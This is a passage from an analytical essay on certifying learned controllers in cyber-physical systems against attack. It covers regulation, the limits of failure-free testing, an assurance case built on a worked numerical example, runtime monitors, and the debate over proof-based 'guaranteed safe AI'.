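The study probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. Jablonski and colleagues chose and coded the documents themselves, starting from a chart of military policy, so defence rules carry a lot of weight. They counted what the texts require, not what operators do. They took IT catalogues as written, without allowing for the adjustments that operators make for physical systems, although NIST's OT guide contains an adapted version of SP 800-53. Some requirements for safe states fall under withstanding rather than recovering only because each clause could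 have just one label. They acknowledge that referring to a specialist standard is reasonable if it is the right one. None of this changes the basic pattern that rules seldom require evidence of how the plant itself behaves under attack.

### When security measures endanger the plant

Security measures can themselves destabilise a control loop. Jablonski and colleagues mention encrypted connections whose opening exchange takes longer than the 100 milliseconds that some safety loops allow. If the running example's controller acts every 50 milliseconds, a 100-millisecond delay lasts two steps, enough to make the loop unstable without any push. The danger is greatest when a link has to reconnect during operation, because reconnecting repeats the exchange. Jablonski and colleagues also cite building controls whose lockout function denied operators access in emergencies.

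*Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) attributes such conflicts to differences in how safety and security engineers think. It describes safety engineers as conservative and strict in defining the operating environment. Security engineers weigh risks against benefits, have no universal measure of acceptable risk and must revise their arguments more often. A software update that security engineers consider urgent can therefore be unwelcome to safety engineers. In the running example, an update that delays readings by one step would invalidate the proof for the rule −x.

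The framework uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to connect independent safety and security assessments. The safety assessment follows IEC 61508, and the security assessment follows Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Each team can keep its own methods. The probabilities are the weak point, because an attacker who knows which weakness the analysis rates as unlikely may choose it for that reason.

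*Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) requires access decisions to account for physical plausibility, redundancy and uncertainty, because authentication cannot show that a reading is physically correct. Plausibility checks would catch a crude falsification but not the growing offset. The paper also requires the physical effects of each restriction to be assessed, since blocking a suspicious device can itself cause harm. In the running example, cutting off a suspected controller has the same effect as switching off the motor.

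Jablonski and colleagues propose a policy requiring operators to trace each digital control to a physical hazard it prevents, and to install fallbacks that don't depend on computers, such as mechanical interlocks. In the running example, a mechanical stop would still work even if an attacker falsified readings or commands, provided the plant could survive hitting it. Jablonski and colleagues expect such designs to cost more than ordinary ones and recommend public subsidies to cover the difference.

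### Objections to prescriptive rules

A rule that specifies the solution is easy to check, but the solution can be wrong for a particular plant. One such rule, a 2021 US security directive, required rail operators to separate their networks. A rule proposed in 2024 would instead let them set up their own risk management programmes. Jablonski and colleagues consider this a step backwards because a plan could replace a physical safeguard.

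Flexible rules are easier to justify where the right answer depends on dynamics. A standard that tested controllers with steady pushes and ranked them by the resulting error would rank the control law −2.1x above −0.7x, even though −2.1x greatly amplifies pushes that alternate in direction. An attacker could also learn from a published test which inputs nobody is required to check.

Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, argue that established safety standards suit closed and simpler systems. They want machines to assess risk during operation instead of relying only on an analysis made before sale. A robot could then slow down near people and work faster when alone. But safety would also depend more heavily on live readings, which an attacker may be able to falsify.

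Others object to the amount of regulation. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment mainly allowed more time without fixing this. The objection has some force for learned controllers, whose makers may have to satisfy machinery, AI and cybersecurity rules at once. But whether the rules include the right tests is a separate question, since a manufacturer could produce extensive documentation without stating the largest steady push its machine can withstand.

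Insurers could impose requirements faster than legislators. After the July attacks on controllers at American water utilities, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, recommended that insurers ask for evidence of careful cyber-engineering before they issue a policy, and eventually have a qualified engineer verify it. Independent checks seem to matter. In a 2025 survey of defence contractors cited by Jablonski and colleagues, 69% claimed to comply with a NIST standard for protecting data, but only 30% had passed a verified assessment. Checking a learned controller would be harder than checking data protection, because the engineer would first have to decide which pushes, readings and training data an attacker could plausibly control.

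## What evidence a certifier would need

A long record of operation without failures is useful to a certifier, but nobody can collect one long enough for the most demanding safety targets, and it is weak evidence about a plant under attack. The certifier also needs an argument for why the controller stays within its limits, with evidence for every assumption.

### What failure-free hours can show

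If a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of no failure in n independent hours is e^(−λn). This probability falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so after n hours without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. To show a rate below one failure in a billion hours, the tester needs three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years with one machine or 34 years with 10,000 machines running continuously. If the controller changes, the test has to start again.

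*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, sets out the classic version of this argument. If a system has a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, just waiting for its first failure would take over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000.

They also considered two shortcuts. The first, testing faster than real time, helps only with slow systems. Testing a program that receives one input a day would take 1.3 years at a tenth of a second per input, but a flight controller already handles ten or more inputs a second. The second is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. On that trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one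 would take 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) reached a similar conclusion. Their follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), notes that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts then concern the simulator and the program that judges each result. For a learned controller, the simulator contains a model of the plant, so evidence from simulated hours depends on that model, just as a proof does. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top integrity level but describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way.

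An adversary also chooses the conditions instead of sampling them. Suppose the ordinary disturbances in the running example are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The motor would saturate only if the error exceeded 12 times its own standard deviation, so the rule −0.7x would almost certainly pass three billion hours of testing. But a steady push of 0.8 still takes the error past 3 in 12 steps.

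*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) makes the same point about AI systems in general, arguing that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. Conditions can also change without hostile intent. Its example is people driving more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would undermine a safety record from earlier traffic.

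### Combining tests with other evidence

Tests support stronger claims when the assessor has other evidence too. Suppose a proof and a design review make an assessor 90% sure that the controller has no fault that ordinary operation could trigger, and the assessor assumes the worst about the other 10%. After 10,000 failure-free hours, by Bayes' rule, the probability of a failure in the next hour is at most about 4 in a million. The tests alone would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 per hour.

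*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines conservative Bayesian arguments when tests may not be independent. This problem is common in controller testing, because a thousand hours in the same calm weather are not a thousand independent tests.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof is evidence that a system has no faults, not that its failures are rare. The difference matters for machines with long lives. A controller that fails on average once in 100,000 hours will almost certainly fail within a million hours. If a controller has a 90% chance of being free of faults, it has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it runs. But the assessor has little basis for a figure such as 90%, because nobody systematically records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini also found that combined evidence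 often falls several orders of magnitude short of what the most critical systems require.

Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect reject probabilities for design faults altogether, arguing that demanding figures nobody can establish wastes resources and encourages self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between certification methods still requires judging which one would result in fewer accidents, and that probability is the natural way to express that judgement.

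The 10,000 hours are of little benefit against an adversary, because they show only that ordinary conditions rarely trigger any remaining fault, and an adversary can trigger it deliberately. The assessor is left with a figure close to the original 10%.

### An assurance case for the running example

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for its intended use. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes it as a main claim supported by lower claims, which rest on evidence such as test results, simulations and formal reviews. A committee of the US National Academies wants developers to carry the burden of proof, with software "guilty until proven innocent". Showing that they followed good practice would not be enough.

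The argument should separate facts from inferences. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) illustrates this with a case from the nuclear industry, where a test report shows that a system passed N tests. Whether those tests establish the system's reliability depends on the assumptions of the statistical method, so the improved version of the case includes a separate claim about these assumptions, which needs its own evidence.

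In the running example, the main claim is that the error never exceeds 1.2 in either direction. The one-step proof given earlier supports this claim by showing that the range from −1.2 to 1.2 is forward-invariant. The table lists the six premises the proof rests on. Each row changes one premise, keeps the others, and assumes the worst pushes allowed.

| Premise | Possible evidence | Limit on the error after a small breach | Cost can grow without bound if |
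|---|---|---|---|
| The error starts within ±1.2 | Check with a protected sensor before starting | 1.8, if it starts at 1.8 | it starts above 2 |
| No push exceeds 0.6 | A physical barrier | 1.4, for pushes of up to 0.7 | pushes exceed 0.714 |
| The plant multiplies its error by 1.2 | Protected measurements | 1.33, if the factor is 1.25 | the factor exceeds 1.28 |
| Sensor readings are true | A second, protected sensor | 1.34, if readings are off by up to 0.1 | they are off by more than 0.57 |
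| The motor can deliver 1 | Regular load tests | still 1.2, if it can deliver 0.84 | it delivers less than 0.84 |
| The controller applies −0.7x | Comparison of the installed file with the verified one | 1.5, if it applies −0.6x | the rule is weaker than −0.5x |

A small breach only loosens the bound, but a large enough breach of any of the six can make the cost unbounded. The margins differ widely. An error of just 7% in the growth factor is enough to lose control of the plant, so the certifier should examine that measurement especially carefully. A weakening motor can cause failure without warning, since the original bound still holds in full at 84% strength, but at 83% a steady push of 0.6 makes the error grow without limit.

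Small breaches can also combine. The plant tolerates either pushes of 0.7 or a growth factor of 1.25 alone, but it diverges under both together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a framework for certifying robots, warns against pooling evidence without considering dependence and common causes. One intruder in the control computer could falsify the readings, weaken the rule and alter the logs at the same time.

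The list of premises can be incomplete. None of the six covers timing. If every reading arrives one step late, the undisturbed plant still settles, but an adversary can push with −0.6 until the error rests at −1.2 and then switch to +0.6. The error goes to 0, 1.44 and 2.33, then grows without limit. All six premises hold throughout, because each reading was correct when the sensor took it and no push exceeded 0.6 in magnitude.

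The certifier's remaining doubt is therefore mostly about the six premises, since anyone can check the algebra. If each premise has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false may be as high as 6%. That level of confidence is useful, but a 6% chance is far higher than one in a billion.

### What a requirement would have to specify

A rule for learned controllers would have to specify the permitted operating region, the adversary and the numerical bound together. For the running example, it could require the error to start within ±1.2 and allow for pushes of up to 0.6 in any order, reading errors of up to 0.05, growth factors from 1.18 to 1.22 and a motor that delivers at least 0.9. The error stays within 1.33 under all of these conditions at once, so the manufacturer would have to show that damage starts above 1.33. Song and colleagues express the same condition using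 sets, requiring that the proven set not overlap with the states that the authority considers unsafe.

The description of the adversary also has to specify which readings, commands, messages and training data the adversary can change, and how long they can delay a message. Otherwise, a manufacturer could choose a weak adversary after seeing which proof succeeds.

Validating the model means measuring the plant, and an adversary can interfere with the measurements. If ordinary disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1, 100 one-step tests, each starting from an error of 1, determine the growth factor to within about 0.02 with 95% confidence. But an adversary who adds a constant push of −0.08 during the tests makes a growth factor of 1.28 look like 1.20. Repeating the tests from an error of −1 exposes this, because the same push then makes the factor look like 1.36. An adversary who can see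 the state could avoid detection by reversing the push too, so the tests should take place where nobody can interfere.

From then on, the test records need protected storage, and the plant needs at least one protected sensor that responds to every unstable motion.

A monitor should check the premises while the plant runs. In the running example, it can subtract the predicted error from the measured one, and a difference above 0.6 means a premise has failed. Suppose a steady push of 0.8 begins while the plant is on target. The monitor detects the push at the first step, when the error is 0.8, and switches to the backup rule −1.2x, which holds the error at 0.8. But if the error was already 1.2 when the push began, it is 1.4 at detection, and even the motor's full strength can't stop it from growing. The backup works only if the error was at most 0.4 before the push.

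The manufacturer should have to prove that the fallback works from every state in which the monitor might first detect that a premise of the safety guarantee no longer holds. Requiring only a monitor and a fallback would not ensure this. If no software fallback can work from all of those states, the plant needs a stronger motor or a mechanical stop that it can hit without damage.

Updates can also make an assurance case out of date. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that traditional cases assume a fairly stable product and changes that people manage, whereas AI tools may change a system faster than people can revise the case by hand. It recommends recording both changes in assumptions and events that invalidate the argument. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly recommends that the case specify in advance which changes or observations require a new assessment.

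Some updates don't need a new proof. In the running example, the bound of 1.2 holds for any gain between 0.7 and 1.7, even if the gain changes at every step, because any gain in that range makes the unsaturated loop at least halve the error before the next push. A fixed check outside the learner could enforce that range, so the controller could keep learning within it and would need recertification only for a change beyond it. Finding such a family of safe updates is much harder for a neural network, so requiring a proof for each new version is more realistic.

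### Proof-based AI safety

Some AI safety researchers want to extend this kind of argument well beyond feedback control. Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the system against both. In the running example, the world model is the plant's equation with its limits, the specification is the bound of 1.2, and the verifier is the one-step proof.

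The guarantee can be absolute, a proven limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that converges with more computing time. Above certain levels of risk or capability, developers would have to supply the evidence themselves.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and deeper theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using theory, although better materials and inspections presumably also lowered the failure rate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area, but notes that sound abstractions of physical laws are still hard to construct.

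### The dispute over physical models

Critics consider that difficulty decisive. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the physical world is known only through approximate models and incomplete measurements. In one of his examples, the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars, engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proofs did not cover the landing or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only a fifth of the failure risk to software. Dickson also notes that self-driving cars, despite years of investment, come with no proof that they won't crash.

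Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A proof relative to a world model leaves open whether the model matches reality, so Hatfield-Dodds would rather examine the threats directly. Hatfield-Dodds also describes networks with billions of parameters as far too large to verify. The objection about size applies less here, since many controllers in published control proofs have only a few hundred neurons.

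Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that guarantees are about models, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature is below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 degrees or 45. Such a model also doesn't need exact initial conditions. The proof in the running example likewise covers every starting error within ±1.2, and can cover every growth factor in a range.

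Dickson's objection still applies to the range, which someone has to measure, but this is far easier than measuring safety directly. Determining the growth factor with 95% confidence takes 100 steps, while showing a failure rate of one in a billion with the same confidence takes three billion hours. The proof replaces a question about an extremely rare event with questions about a few quantities, some of which are easy to measure.

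Past measurements can't establish a limit on the pushes, because an adversary may push harder than anyone has before. The certifier needs a physical reason for the limit, such as a fence or the greatest force that equipment of a certain size can exert. Where no such reason exists, as with the range of objects someone could place in front of a camera, the critics' case is much stronger.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives an example that shows how far practice is from a guarantee. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation and approximated the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This was good enough to beat most people, but nobody has proved how large the approximation's error can be. A commenter on the reply calls claims that useful, sound approximations are feasible "risible". The reply also suggests that a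 monitor could compare the model with reality and switch to a backup if they differ. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on premises and the monitor checks some of them. The same commenter considers monitoring an excellent idea, but wrongly calls it pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee.

Steve Omohundro, co-author of another proposal for provably safe systems, argued in reply to Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones whose safety is provable. He also argued that physics and engineering already supply precise models. Another commenter objects that engineers often take their models from experiments instead of deriving them from fundamental physics, and overbuild to suppress the effects they can't model. Both practices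 can help with a controller. A measured range is enough for the proof if it contains the plant's behaviour, and a stronger motor would widen most of the margins in the assurance case.

The largest public test of these ideas, *Safeguarded AI*, has moved away from physical systems for now. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the £59 million programme. ARIA had planned a second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, which combine computers with physical equipment, but it cancelled the call and made cybersecurity the programme's main focus, with £22 million for eight projects. It attributes the change to unexpectedly fast progress in AI, not to a failure of the physical projects. The first-round projects will run to completion, but the programme will produce less evidence than planned on the question that divides Dickson and Ammann.

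Ammann now directs the programme, whose revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), still includes proofs for neural controllers. In it, she expects AI to do the hard work of finding certificates and a small trusted program to check them, so that people can concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions. She also identifies a practical obstacle for regulators, who need good reason to believe that a vendor's proof is about the system in question.
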